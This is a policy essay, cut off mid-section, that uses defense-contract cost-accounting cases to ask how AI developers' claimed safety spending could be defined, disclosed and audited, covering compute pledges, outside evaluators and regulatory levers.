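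Newport News Shipbuilding charged about $74 million of its tanker design work to independent research. It spread that cost over all its contracts, and the Navy provided between 85% and 99% of its yearly revenue. By the government's count, the yard charged 1.64 million hours of design and engineering to research and about 217,000 hours to the tankers. These figures come from *United States v. Newport News Shipbuilding, Inc.* (E.D. Va. 2003).

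The yard said it was designing a class of tanker that it could sell to anyone, and charged each ship with the cost of adapting the design to that ship's buyer. The government replied that there was no separate class design, and that the yard had shifted the cost of designing money-losing ships to the Navy. Both accounts fit some of the evidence. The yard had announced its tanker program before it had any buyers, but it changed the design to suit the first buyer. Its first estimate charged 120,000 engineering hours to the first tanker, and a later budget charged only 10,000.

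In July 2003 Judge Ellis ruled that a contract requires any work needed to carry it out, even work its text never mentions. Design work could count as independent research if the yard did it before signing a contract, but after signing, any design work the ships needed belonged to the contract, even if the same drawings would help sell other ships. He concluded that most of the yard's charges broke the rule. A trial would still have to decide whether some charges were proper and whether the yard had known the others were false.

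The trial never took place. In August, Newport News agreed to pay $60 million, according to the Justice Department. (The $80 million in the announcement's title includes $20 million for unrelated allegations about target drones.) A court had found the general practice wrong, but nobody established that it was fraud.

Some of the advice the yard received was encouraging. William Keevan of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whom the accounting profession had twice nominated to the Cost Accounting Standards Board, testified that he had approved the method at a 1995 meeting. In an outline prepared for that meeting, his firm called the approach "theoretically appropriate". But it also warned that the first tanker contracts required the yard to "design" the ships, which supported the government's view, and suggested that the yard consider telling the government what it was doing. The yard's vice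 president for contracts wrote that year that "multiple interpretations are possible."

He had good grounds for saying so, because government agencies disagreed with each other. In 1974 GAO objected when the engine maker Pratt & Whitney charged design work on commercial aircraft engines to independent research, even though it already had orders for them. GAO later asked for a rule that expressly excluded work a contract implicitly required. In 1977 the Defense Department sided with the contractors and called that wording too imprecise. Nobody clarified the rule in the 26 years before Ellis's decision.

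DCAA seems to have questioned these charges without a whistleblower, though slowly. The yard said DCAA had, by December 1995, a copy of the work order that set out the yard's charging policy. An auditor mentioned possible concerns about research charges in February 1996, and by July 1997 DCAA was asking detailed questions about the tankers. The disputed charges continued until 1999, and the government sued in 2003.

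#### ATK's rocket motor

Seven years after the tanker ruling, a higher court interpreted the same words the opposite way. In the mid-1990s, the rocket motor maker ATK Thiokol decided to upgrade its Castor IVA-XL motor. Mitsubishi wanted to buy the upgraded motor and was willing to pay for fitting it to Japanese launch vehicles, but refused to pay for the general upgrade. ATK charged the upgrade to independent research and told the government so in 1997. The Defense Department had reviewed ATK's method periodically since 1990 and found that it followed the rules, but in 1999 a contracting officer rejected the charge, reasoning that ATK could not have delivered the motors without the upgrade.

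In *ATK Thiokol, Inc. v. United States* (2010), the Federal Circuit found the wording and history of the rule on research costs inconclusive. The officials who wrote the rule had rejected both industry's request to exclude only work that a contract "specifically required" and GAO's request to exclude work that it "implicitly required". The court turned to the rule on bid costs, which uses the same phrase. An official interpretation of Standard 402 treats bid costs as belonging to an existing contract only if the contract specifically requires the bid. The court applied that test to research as well and ruled for ATK.

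Suppose a company signs a commercial contract for engines and then spends $10 million finishing their design, and the government reimburses 80% of the company's research pool. The government would pay nothing toward the design under Ellis's test, but $8 million under the Federal Circuit's test unless the contract specifically calls for the design work.

Ellis pointed out that a company writes its own commercial contracts, so it could leave out any mention of design and pass the cost to the government. The government made a similar argument in the ATK case, and the Federal Circuit replied that the first customer for a new product would otherwise bear the whole cost of developing it, even if the company later sold it to many others. An auditor can apply the Federal Circuit's test by reading the contract, but a company can manipulate the result through the contract's wording. Ellis's test is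 harder to manipulate but requires someone to judge which work the product needed.

The facts explain some of the difference. The tanker contracts said "design", and Ellis doubted that most of the yard's charges would have passed even the narrower test. Mitsubishi had expressly refused to pay for the motor's upgrade. In *Design Effort Explicitly Excluded From Commercial Contract Work Qualified As IR&D* (2005), the law firm Crowell & Moring compared the tanker ruling with ATK's earlier victory in the trial court and called the pair proof that bad facts make bad law. The Federal Circuit's reading now carries more weight in contract disputes because that court hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims.

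#### Why more records did not help

Large sums depend on this boundary. In fiscal year 1990, 121 defense contractors spent $7.3 billion on independent research and related costs, according to the Court of Federal Claims' opinion in *ATK Thiokol, Inc. v. United States*. In a whistleblower's case against the contractor TRW, a judge at the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California regretted having to settle such an important question in what he called a "linguistic morass".

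An auditor can settle many disputes about misallocation by finding a missing fact, such as which ship a welder worked on or what an invoice paid for. In the tanker case, both sides had the contracts, the work orders and the recorded hours, and could question the people who had made the decisions. Their totals for the hours differed slightly, but neither disputed that the engineers had done the work. They disagreed about what the work was for, and the same drawings could serve both a ship on order and a class of ships that the yard hoped to sell later. Ellis did not have to decide which purpose mattered more, because for most of the charges he needed only to know whether the ships on order required the work and when the yard had signed the contract.

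## Could allocation rules measure an AI developer's safety spending?

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It promised the effort a share of its computing power: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members.

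Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received close to 20%. OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between resets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. His sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

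The evidence that the team got little is fairly strong. Whether OpenAI broke its promise is less clear, because the company had not explained how it would count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the figure meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, a team that received 1 or 2% in its first year was on schedule, and the four years don't end until July 2027. OpenAI also wrote later that it had committed the 20% to AI safety, which could include other teams' work.

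The words "secured to date" also tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. The company's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute, used 25 in the first year, and then tripled its use every year as it bought more. Over four years it would use 25, 75, 225 and 675 units, or 1,000 in all. The 20 promised units would be 2% of that, so OpenAI could keep its promise and still use 98% of its compute for other things.

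### What developers disclose now

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a more precise figure on September 17, 2026. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to July 20 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures.

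Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company tracks compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chip-hours are easier to measure than researchers' intentions, but to calculate the 6% figure, someone at Anthropic had to decide which chip-hours were for safety.

Unlike OpenAI's pledge, the 6% has a clear period and base, but it is still hard to convert into dollars. Anthropic's October 26 filing to sell shares to the public showed $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If half of that went to research, 6% of the research part would be about $270 million, and if a fifth did, about $110 million. Both estimates leave out most staff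 costs and assume that one week in July was typical of the preceding six months.

Rapid growth adds to the difficulty. By your figures, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. If a developer growing that fast kept its quarterly safety spending steady, safety's share of spending could fall by more than half.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty sets no minimum for safety spending, and investors couldn't use it to work out how much the company spends on safety.

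OpenAI's next 20% figure was for the compute that new monitoring adds to ordinary work, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If every 100 units of compute for ordinary work need another 20 for monitoring, monitoring takes a sixth of the total, or about 17%. A company that monitored all its work this way could say that it devoted about 17% of its compute to safety without funding any of the research that OpenAI promised in 2023.

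### One budget, four answers

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research. It spends $300 million on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and $200 million on evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities. It spends $500 million on security, including protecting its models from theft. Another $1 billion goes to training that makes a model both safer and more useful, for example by teaching it to follow instructions more reliably. The other $8 billion goes to work unrelated to safety.

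| What the developer counts as safety | Safety spending | Share of research |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | $300 million | 3% |
| Also evaluations | $500 million | 5% |
| Also security | $1 billion | 10% |
| Also the training that serves both purposes | $2 billion | 20% |

An AI developer could argue for counting both security and evaluations as safety spending, but both also serve commercial purposes. Security protects the public, because a stolen model could help criminals, but it also protects the company's most valuable property. Evaluations can reveal that a model would help someone build a weapon, and they also show whether the product is ready to sell.

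A rule like Standard 401, which requires contractors to estimate and record costs in the same way, would stop the developer from switching between these lines. Suppose the developer promises to spend 10% on safety, counting only the first three groups. The next year it cuts security spending by $300 million, to $200 million, and counts $300 million of the training instead. It still reports $1 billion and 10%, but it has spent $300 million less on the work it promised. Under the rule, it would have to report 7%, or disclose the change and report both years under the new definition.

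Suppose two teams train models to refuse requests for help with crimes. One belongs to the safety department and the other to the product department, and the company counts only the first as safety. Under a rule like Standard 402, it would have to count both teams or neither, unless it could show that their work differed. The Standard also bans double counting. If the company put the $1 billion of training under safety in one statement and under product development in another, its categories would add up to $11 billion, although it spent only $10 billion.

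Even the $300 million for alignment research depends on how the company divides its shared costs. Suppose the $10 billion consists of $1 billion for researchers' pay, $6 billion for chips, and a $3 billion pool of shared costs. A third of the pool covers costs such as offices and recruiting, which grow with the number of staff. The rest covers costs such as electricity and maintenance, which grow with chip use. The alignment team has 7% of the staff and uses 2% of the chip time, so its direct costs are $70 million for pay and $120 million for chips.

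| How the company divides the $3 billion pool | Alignment's share of the pool | Alignment research in total | Share of all research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by number of staff | $210 million | $400 million | 4% |
| All by chip time | $60 million | $250 million | 2.5% |
| Staff costs by staff, chip costs by chip time | $110 million | $300 million | 3% |

A developer that wanted to look careful would allocate the pool by staff and report $100 million more than under the third method. Standard 418 would prohibit this if the difference was material, as it would at the plant. The rule works here because applying it doesn't require a definition of safety.

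### What the rules would leave open

None of these rules would determine whether the right figure is 3%, 5%, 10% or 20%. A company could define safety as anything that makes a model more reliable, count the whole $1 billion of training as safety spending, and still comply with the rules as long as it applied that definition consistently.

In defense contracting, Part 31's limits on allowable costs settle this kind of question. The government could impose those limits because it was the customer and could refuse to buy on other terms. An AI developer's safety spending has no such customer, so someone would have to write an equivalent list and would need enough standing for developers to accept it.

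The $1 billion of training would be hard to classify even with a list. Suppose training the model only for usefulness would have cost $900 million, and training it only for safety would have cost $700 million. The company could count only the $100 million that safety added to the cost of training for usefulness, which brings total safety spending to 11% of research, or it could count the full $700 million, which brings the total to 17%. It could also divide the $1 billion in proportion to the two separate costs, which gives safety about $440 million and a total of 14%.

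The Standards don't rank benefit and cause, and the two lead to different answers here. Safety caused only $100 million of the cost but may have received a much larger share of the benefit. An auditor would also struggle to check any of the three answers, because they depend on what the company would have spent on training runs that never took place, whereas the tanker engineers at Newport News left records of work they had done.

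A fixed formula, like Standard 403's three-factor formula, would avoid the argument. For example, a rule could count half the cost of all such training as safety spending. No one could show that half was the right fraction, but the rule would prevent a developer from choosing a larger one.

Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a stricter rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. In the example, the $1 billion of training would no longer count as safety spending, and safety's share could not exceed 10%. Dean and Larsen also want developers to log all their computing work and publish how they divide it. Their sample disclosure shows 64% of compute going to capabilities research and 4% to other research.

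Their rule errs against the developer, which makes it harder to abuse. They admit that it lacks a precise definition and has many edge cases. Methods that make models safer also often make them more pleasant or dependable to use. If work on such methods never counted, a developer that cared about its published share might have a reason to prefer safety research that nobody could put in a product.

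This boundary also affects how much a developer gives up by promising a fixed share of its compute to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. With the fixed shares tested, the developer gave up little by committing to one before anyone knew how well safety research would work, except when that research also advanced capabilities. So the training that is hardest to classify may also make a fixed percentage a poor promise.

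### Who gains from a generous count

A defense contractor gains by moving costs onto government contracts, and the government wants the total to be low because it pays. That gave Rickover a reason to investigate Shipbuilder Y, whose bills the Navy was paying. An AI developer gains by moving costs into the safety category, but much of the public that reads the figure wants it to be high, so a padded figure has no natural opponent. Someone who reads that a developer spends 20% on safety, when 10% would be fairer, isn't charged any more as a result and may be pleased.

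DCAA auditors would recognize these tricks. A developer can leave failed training runs out of its total spending, much as the plant left commercial repair hours out of its allocation base. If the developer spent $2 billion of the $10 billion on models it abandoned and omits that amount, its $1 billion of safety work rises from 10% of the total to 12.5%. In both cases, the auditor should look for costs that don't belong in the favored category and costs missing from the total.

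The remedy would have to differ, because a developer that overstates its safety spending has usually taken no money to repay. The nearest equivalent to a cost impact would be a restatement showing the old and new shares together, which might embarrass the company but cost it little.

Investors could restore some of the missing tension, since safety spending may reduce their profits. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That is one reader's judgment, but a company could plausibly want to reassure investors in this way. If a company stresses its safety spending to the public and its financial discipline to shareholders, an auditor can compare the two accounts. Judge Wilkinson thought contractors' tax returns were useful for the same kind of comparison.

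### Seven principles for counting AI costs

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles to prevent developers from underreporting a model's cost or computing. Developers gain by underreporting because some laws impose duties on them only if a model exceeds a cost or computing threshold. The paper takes its comparisons from financial accounting and doesn't mention the Cost Accounting Standards, but most of its principles would be useful for measuring safety spending.

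| Principle | Use in measuring safety spending |
|---|---|
| Count all the costs and compute that go into a project | Carries over, mainly for the total |
| Leave out the cost of free, openly available resources | Carries over; a developer takes no credit for tools that others built |
| Exempt work done only to reduce risks to society | Carries over as a strict definition of safety |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Carries over, if the developer explains them |
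| Require itemized reports | Carries over, and resembles a disclosure statement |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute | Carries over in part; a developer could report both shares |
| Update the thresholds and standards regularly | Conflicts with comparing one year with the next |

The first principle would deal with the abandoned training runs. Casper and colleagues illustrate it with the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of a more powerful model, R1, whose outputs DeepSeek had used to improve V3. Casper and colleagues also criticize guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that would let developers leave out discarded branches of work.

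Their third principle defines safety work as activities that a developer undertakes only to reduce risks to society and that don't make the model more capable. Their examples are filtering images of child abuse out of training data, training models to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. In the $10 billion budget, the alignment research and most of the evaluations might qualify, but the $1 billion of training would not. Security would be arguable, because the company would guard its models even if theft endangered no one else.

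The exemption is meant to keep a developer from crossing a regulatory threshold because it did more testing. But it also gives a company near the threshold a legal reason to classify its work as safety, in addition to the wish to look responsible. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers may pass off ordinary progress as safety work, and that the two are hard to separate. For each exemption, they would require a rigorous justification that an auditor could check. The auditor would then have a written argument to test, much as Newport News had to defend its tanker charges, though reasonable people might still disagree even when the argument is good.

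Two parts of the paper are poorly suited to measuring safety spending. Its definition of development excludes human labor because the laws in question are about models, but people may be a large part of a safety program. The alignment team in the example has 7% of the staff and 2% of the chip time, so counting only compute would make it look less than a third as large as counting only staff. The paper also suggests that officials might revise the standards as often as every three or six months. That may be right for a threshold that new chips can make obsolete, but a four-year pledge needs a definition that lasts four years, or at least a restatement of earlier figures whenever the definition changes.

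### What a developer would have to write down

A disclosure statement for safety spending could be much shorter than the defense form. It would need to ask at least these questions:

- Which total does the share refer to: research or the whole company, money or compute? Does it include salaries, failed training runs and idle chips?
- Does each of these activities count as safety always, never or sometimes, and if sometimes, when? Alignment research, tests for dangerous abilities, filters that block misuse, monitoring of the company's own AI systems, protection against theft, training models to refuse criminal requests, grants to outside researchers, and policy staff.
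- How does the company treat work that makes a model both safer and more useful?
- Which shared costs does it add to safety, and how does it divide them?
- How does it combine different kinds of chips? Dean and Larsen suggest converting all of them into hours on one reference chip.
- What period does the figure cover? If it is a promise, how much is due each year?
- How does the company reconcile the figure with its financial accounts?
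- What has changed since the last statement, and what would last year's figure have been under the new method?

If OpenAI had answered the first, second and sixth questions in 2023, Kahn's sources could have told him whether the company was behind schedule without having to guess what the schedule was.

Most of these answers would have to be public, unlike a contractor's statement, because the claim is made to the public. A developer might object that a detailed breakdown of its computing would help its rivals. As a partial answer, Dean and Larsen propose that each company publish its overall allocation and descriptions of about 30 of its projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. Readers could then check whether a project labeled as safety appeared to be safety work, without learning what else the company was working on.

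As in defense, a complete statement could still describe a bad method. "We count all work that makes our models more reliable" might be clear enough to pass an adequacy review, and that method would produce a figure of 20%. But a journalist or a rival could then say exactly what was wrong with the figure, which nobody could do with OpenAI's original sentence.

### Spending is not safety

Spending doesn't show whether an AI system is safe. A company can spend $300 million on alignment ideas that fail, and it can take precautions that hardly appear in a research budget. Constantin reported that OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models in the summer of 2026. A pause may delay a company's progress by months and substantially reduce its income, but it adds nothing to its safety spending.

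Outside graders seem to agree that other evidence matters more than spending. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators, such as testing for dangerous abilities, outside review of those tests, and protection for whistleblowers. No indicator's title refers to spending or the share of compute.

Gan's model gives some idea of how much safety compute might reduce the risk of catastrophe if it works. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to early safety research lowers the chance to 51%. In a scenario that starts at 25%, the chance falls to 14%. But the model assumes that safety compute produces knowledge that reduces the danger, so it isn't evidence that any real developer's research does. If early work is worth more, it also matters a great deal whether a company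 means to spend 5% a year or nearly the whole amount in the fourth year.

The objection is right about what a spending figure can prove, but the figure is still worth checking. Engineers and inspectors certify that a submarine can dive and surface safely, while DCAA's auditors answer the narrower question of whether the Navy's money paid for the work it was charged for. A claim such as "We spend 10% of our research budget on safety" is true or false once the company has defined its terms. People may rely on that claim when they decide where to work, whether to invest, or whether a new law is necessary.

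The *AI Safety Index* found that reassuring public messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from what the companies did, and it called stated commitments an unreliable proxy for safety practice. This is another reason to check spending claims, which are among the few such commitments that an accountant could test. If one proved false, readers would have good reason to doubt the company's other assurances, many of which are harder to check.

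The worry is stronger when the figure is used as a target. Casper and colleagues quote the economist Jón Danielsson's warning that any statistical relationship "will break down when used for policy purposes". Suppose the developer in the example counts $1 billion of safety work, or 10%, and then automates its evaluations so that the same tests cost $100 million instead of $200 million. Its models are as well tested as before, but its safety share falls to 9.1%, so it would look worse for having become more efficient, as Rickover's contractor did.

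## What could oblige AI developers to open their books?

DCAA can read a contractor's payroll because the contractor signed a contract under which the government pays its costs. An AI developer that puts $300 million into alignment research is spending its own money or its investors'. No outsider has a right to see the records of that spending unless a law or an agreement grants one.

The US government does buy from AI developers, so it might seem that they already come under the Standards. They mostly don't.

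### Why selling to the Pentagon is not enough

In June 2025 the Department of Defense announced an agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, to develop prototype AI systems. In July it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same ceiling. An ordinary cost-reimbursement contract of that size would have been well above the threshold for full coverage under the Cost Accounting Standards.

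But the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were *other transactions*, a legal form that Congress created for research and prototypes. An other transaction is not a procurement contract, so neither the Federal Acquisition Regulation nor the Standards apply to it automatically, and the parties negotiate the accounting terms. OpenAI's agreement was also for a fixed amount, so the company's costs did not determine what the government paid. The law on prototypes requires agreements above $5 million to let GAO examine the company's records, but it exempts a company that has given no other government body audit access in the past year, as is likely for a newcomer to defense.

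A second exemption covers commercial products and services. An agency that buys ordinary chatbot subscriptions pays a market price or less. In August 2025, the General Services Administration arranged for federal agencies to use ChatGPT for a year at $1 per agency. An agency paying that price doesn't need to know how OpenAI allocates its overhead.

Even if the department signed a large cost-reimbursement contract with an AI developer, section 1826 of the fiscal 2026 defense act would probably exempt the company as a "nontraditional" contractor, meaning one that has not recently done defense work fully covered by the Cost Accounting Standards.

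These exemptions are reasonable in rules meant to keep the government from overpaying. Even full coverage would do little to verify safety spending. The separate project accounts that Standard 420 requires would show an auditor how much the developer had recorded for alignment. But the government's share of independent research would normally be the same whether the company labeled a project safety or product development, so the auditor would have no reason to check the label.

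### When United States Steel said no

The government could write a new audit clause for AI developers and refuse to buy from any company that rejected it. The government had a similar dispute in 1975 over steel for nuclear submarines.

General Dynamics' Electric Boat division, which was building the submarines, wanted to buy from United States Steel under five subcontracts worth almost $7 million, but the steelmaker refused to accept the Standards. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Cost Accounting Standards, Waivers and Compliance* (1976), the record of a congressional hearing, lists the company's three reasons: only half of one percent of its business was related to the government, the Standards might require far-reaching changes to its accounting system, and it thought the law unreasonable for a company in its position.

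The Department of Defense took the company's side and asked the Cost Accounting Standards Board for a waiver in July 1975. The Board's rules required the department to show that no other satisfactory supplier existed and to say what it was doing to find one. In four years the Board had granted only 11 waivers to American companies, all for contracts below $1 million. It refused this one on July 28. Arthur Schoenhaut, the Board's executive secretary, told the committee that a waiver would have led to more waiver requests for United States Steel and might have encouraged other companies to hold out too.

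He also said the company had apparently made no effort to analyze what the Standards would require of it. The company had already accepted them in several contracts worth about $72.5 million in 1972 and 1973, and believed it had complied.

Board staff and DCAA auditors then spent two days with United States Steel in Pittsburgh. On August 15, 18 days after the refusal, the company wrote that its accounting system "as presently constituted" provided the basis for compliance and that it intended to comply wherever no exemption was available.

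Senator Proxmire, who chaired the hearing, was not sure this meant anything. He compared the letter to another senator's advice during the Vietnam War that the United States should declare victory and leave. He had some reason for doubt, because enforcement was weak. The Defense Department had reported 423 violations of the Standards in 1974, and 92 contractors that had departed from their disclosed practices, but Schoenhaut could not say how any of these cases had ended. Schoenhaut also said the government had little information about which subcontracts were supposed to include the Standards.

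The Board got a reluctant company to accept the rules, at least on paper. The Board could hold firm because, unlike the department, it didn't need the steel. The department would probably have given in, and had twice asked the Board for the power to grant waivers itself. Agency heads have since gained that power for contracts of up to $100 million. Subcontracts the size of the five in dispute would now be exempt without a waiver, even after adjusting for inflation.

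AI developers are in a similar position to United States Steel. The ceiling on Anthropic's two-year agreement averaged $100 million a year, or about 0.6% of the company's annualized spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A developer that disliked an audit clause could give up the government's business at little cost, unless it valued the prestige or influence.

The government would have a stronger claim to see developers' books if it helped pay for safety work through grants or a tax credit. An auditor could then check the spending, as DCAA checks contractors' overhead, because the government would be paying part of it. A subsidy would also give the government a reason to want the reported figure low. But it would give developers a new reason to label ordinary research as safety work, and government auditors couldn't examine a company that didn't apply for the money.

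### Which laws reach spending records

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither law requires a developer to disclose what it spends on safety or gives an auditor the right to examine its accounts. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that the company supported such laws but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

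California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them. A false claim about safety spending might break that rule, and the state's attorney general could then demand the records. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of the $10 billion research budget in the earlier example. The law's protection for employees who report dangers may matter more, since an insider exposed the alleged overcharging at Booz Allen. However, the law doesn't give employees a share of any money recovered, so they would take the same risk as that insider for much less reward.

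State laws may not last, either. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill, which would have overridden so much state law that he thought it was not clearly better than passing no bill.

The European Union comes closest to regulating safety budgets. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to give the people who manage severe risks appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing power. The code sets no minimum and does not say how to count these resources. The Act lets the European Commission request any information it needs to judge compliance, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15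 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could probably ask a signatory for its safety budget and the records behind it, but proving that the budget was too small to be "appropriate" would be much harder.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can compel companies to produce documents. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas reportedly covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, but not spending. The FTC could pursue a false spending claim as deception, but it would have to show that the claim was likely to affect customers' decisions, and most customers probably care more about whether a chatbot works than about its developer's research budget.

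The FTC has another power that fits the problem better. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions about their business without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their AI investments and partnerships. A similar order could ask every large developer how it divides its money and compute, using the same definitions throughout. This would need no new law, but it would produce a single study rather than a yearly audit, and the FTC could not publish the companies' trade secrets.

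In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training. He aims to control dangerous models, and his main proposals don't include a budget audit. But an evaluator inside a company could see a good deal of how it uses its chips. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September essay in which Amodei said Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's without waiting for other companies. Anthropic wants these evaluators to come from several organizations. They could check at least the computing part of its safety spending, but only for as long as the company let them.

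### What METR saw, and what it could publish

Anthropic had already begun experimenting with outside access. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models free for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access unprecedented. The access included test scores for unreleased models, forecasts, and figures for the compute used in each kind of training.

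The access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report that no outside reader could have found. The public version, from August, said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, putting the central estimate just under two and calling it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

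A defense auditor would recognize the method from comparing contractors' tax returns with their bills.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it.

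Voluntary access doesn't always lead to heavy redaction. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside their own companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that it omits nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The later study covered how fast a company could improve its models, which would interest rivals more.

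In the Anthropic study, METR had planned to check how the company split its compute between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The reason may have been harmless, such as lack of time, and Anthropic's stated plans still include outside monitoring of such figures. But on September 17, during the same eleven weeks, Anthropic published its own 6% estimate, which the public has no independent check of. DCAA would not need a contractor's consent to finish an audit of costs the government was reimbursing.

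Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. During the assessment, Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

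These ties would trouble a financial auditor, but METR's published criticism of the August risk report suggests that the ties did not silence METR. Gyges's other point, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, is harder to answer. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its access to companies. DCAA's auditors also came under pressure from contractors in the 2000s, but a contractor with a cost-reimbursement contract could not deny them access.

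### Three designs

A government that wanted to verify safety spending could require developers to publish a statement of how they divide their money and compute, require an audit by a private firm under public rules, or create its own audit agency.

| | Published statement | Private auditor under public rules | Government audit agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Readers see only what the developer publishes | The auditor sees internal records, as far as the law or the contract allows | Auditors can demand records and enforce the demand in court |
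| Cost | Low, if the developer already tracks its compute | A few specialists for each developer each year | Perhaps $20 million a year for 100 auditors |
| Independence | None | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Strong toward developers, weaker toward politicians |
| Penalty | Embarrassment, or a fine if the law forbids false statements | A critical opinion, plus any fine the law attaches to it | Fines and orders to correct the figure |

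At DCAA's average of roughly $200,000 per auditor, an agency with a hundred auditors would cost about $20 million and have about 11 auditors for each of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index. People who understand AI training would probably cost considerably more than defense auditors, but even three times that total would be less than 1% of the $10 billion that a single developer spends on research in the earlier example. Cost is therefore a weak argument against any of the three designs.

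#### A published statement

Anthropic's September figures come closest to such a statement so far. According to EconoTimes, besides the 6% for safety, the company estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its research compute in the same week. The two shares might overlap, since an AI system can do safety research, and a good statement would make clear whether they do.

If every developer had to answer the same questions, readers could compare the answers and hold each company to its stated method, but they could not tell whether the company had followed it. For example, if a developer labeled a $50 million training run as safety research when its engineers were improving a product, readers would not be able to tell from the published total. Journalists and employees might expose a large falsehood, as they exposed OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team, but small ones would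 probably go unnoticed.

#### A private auditor

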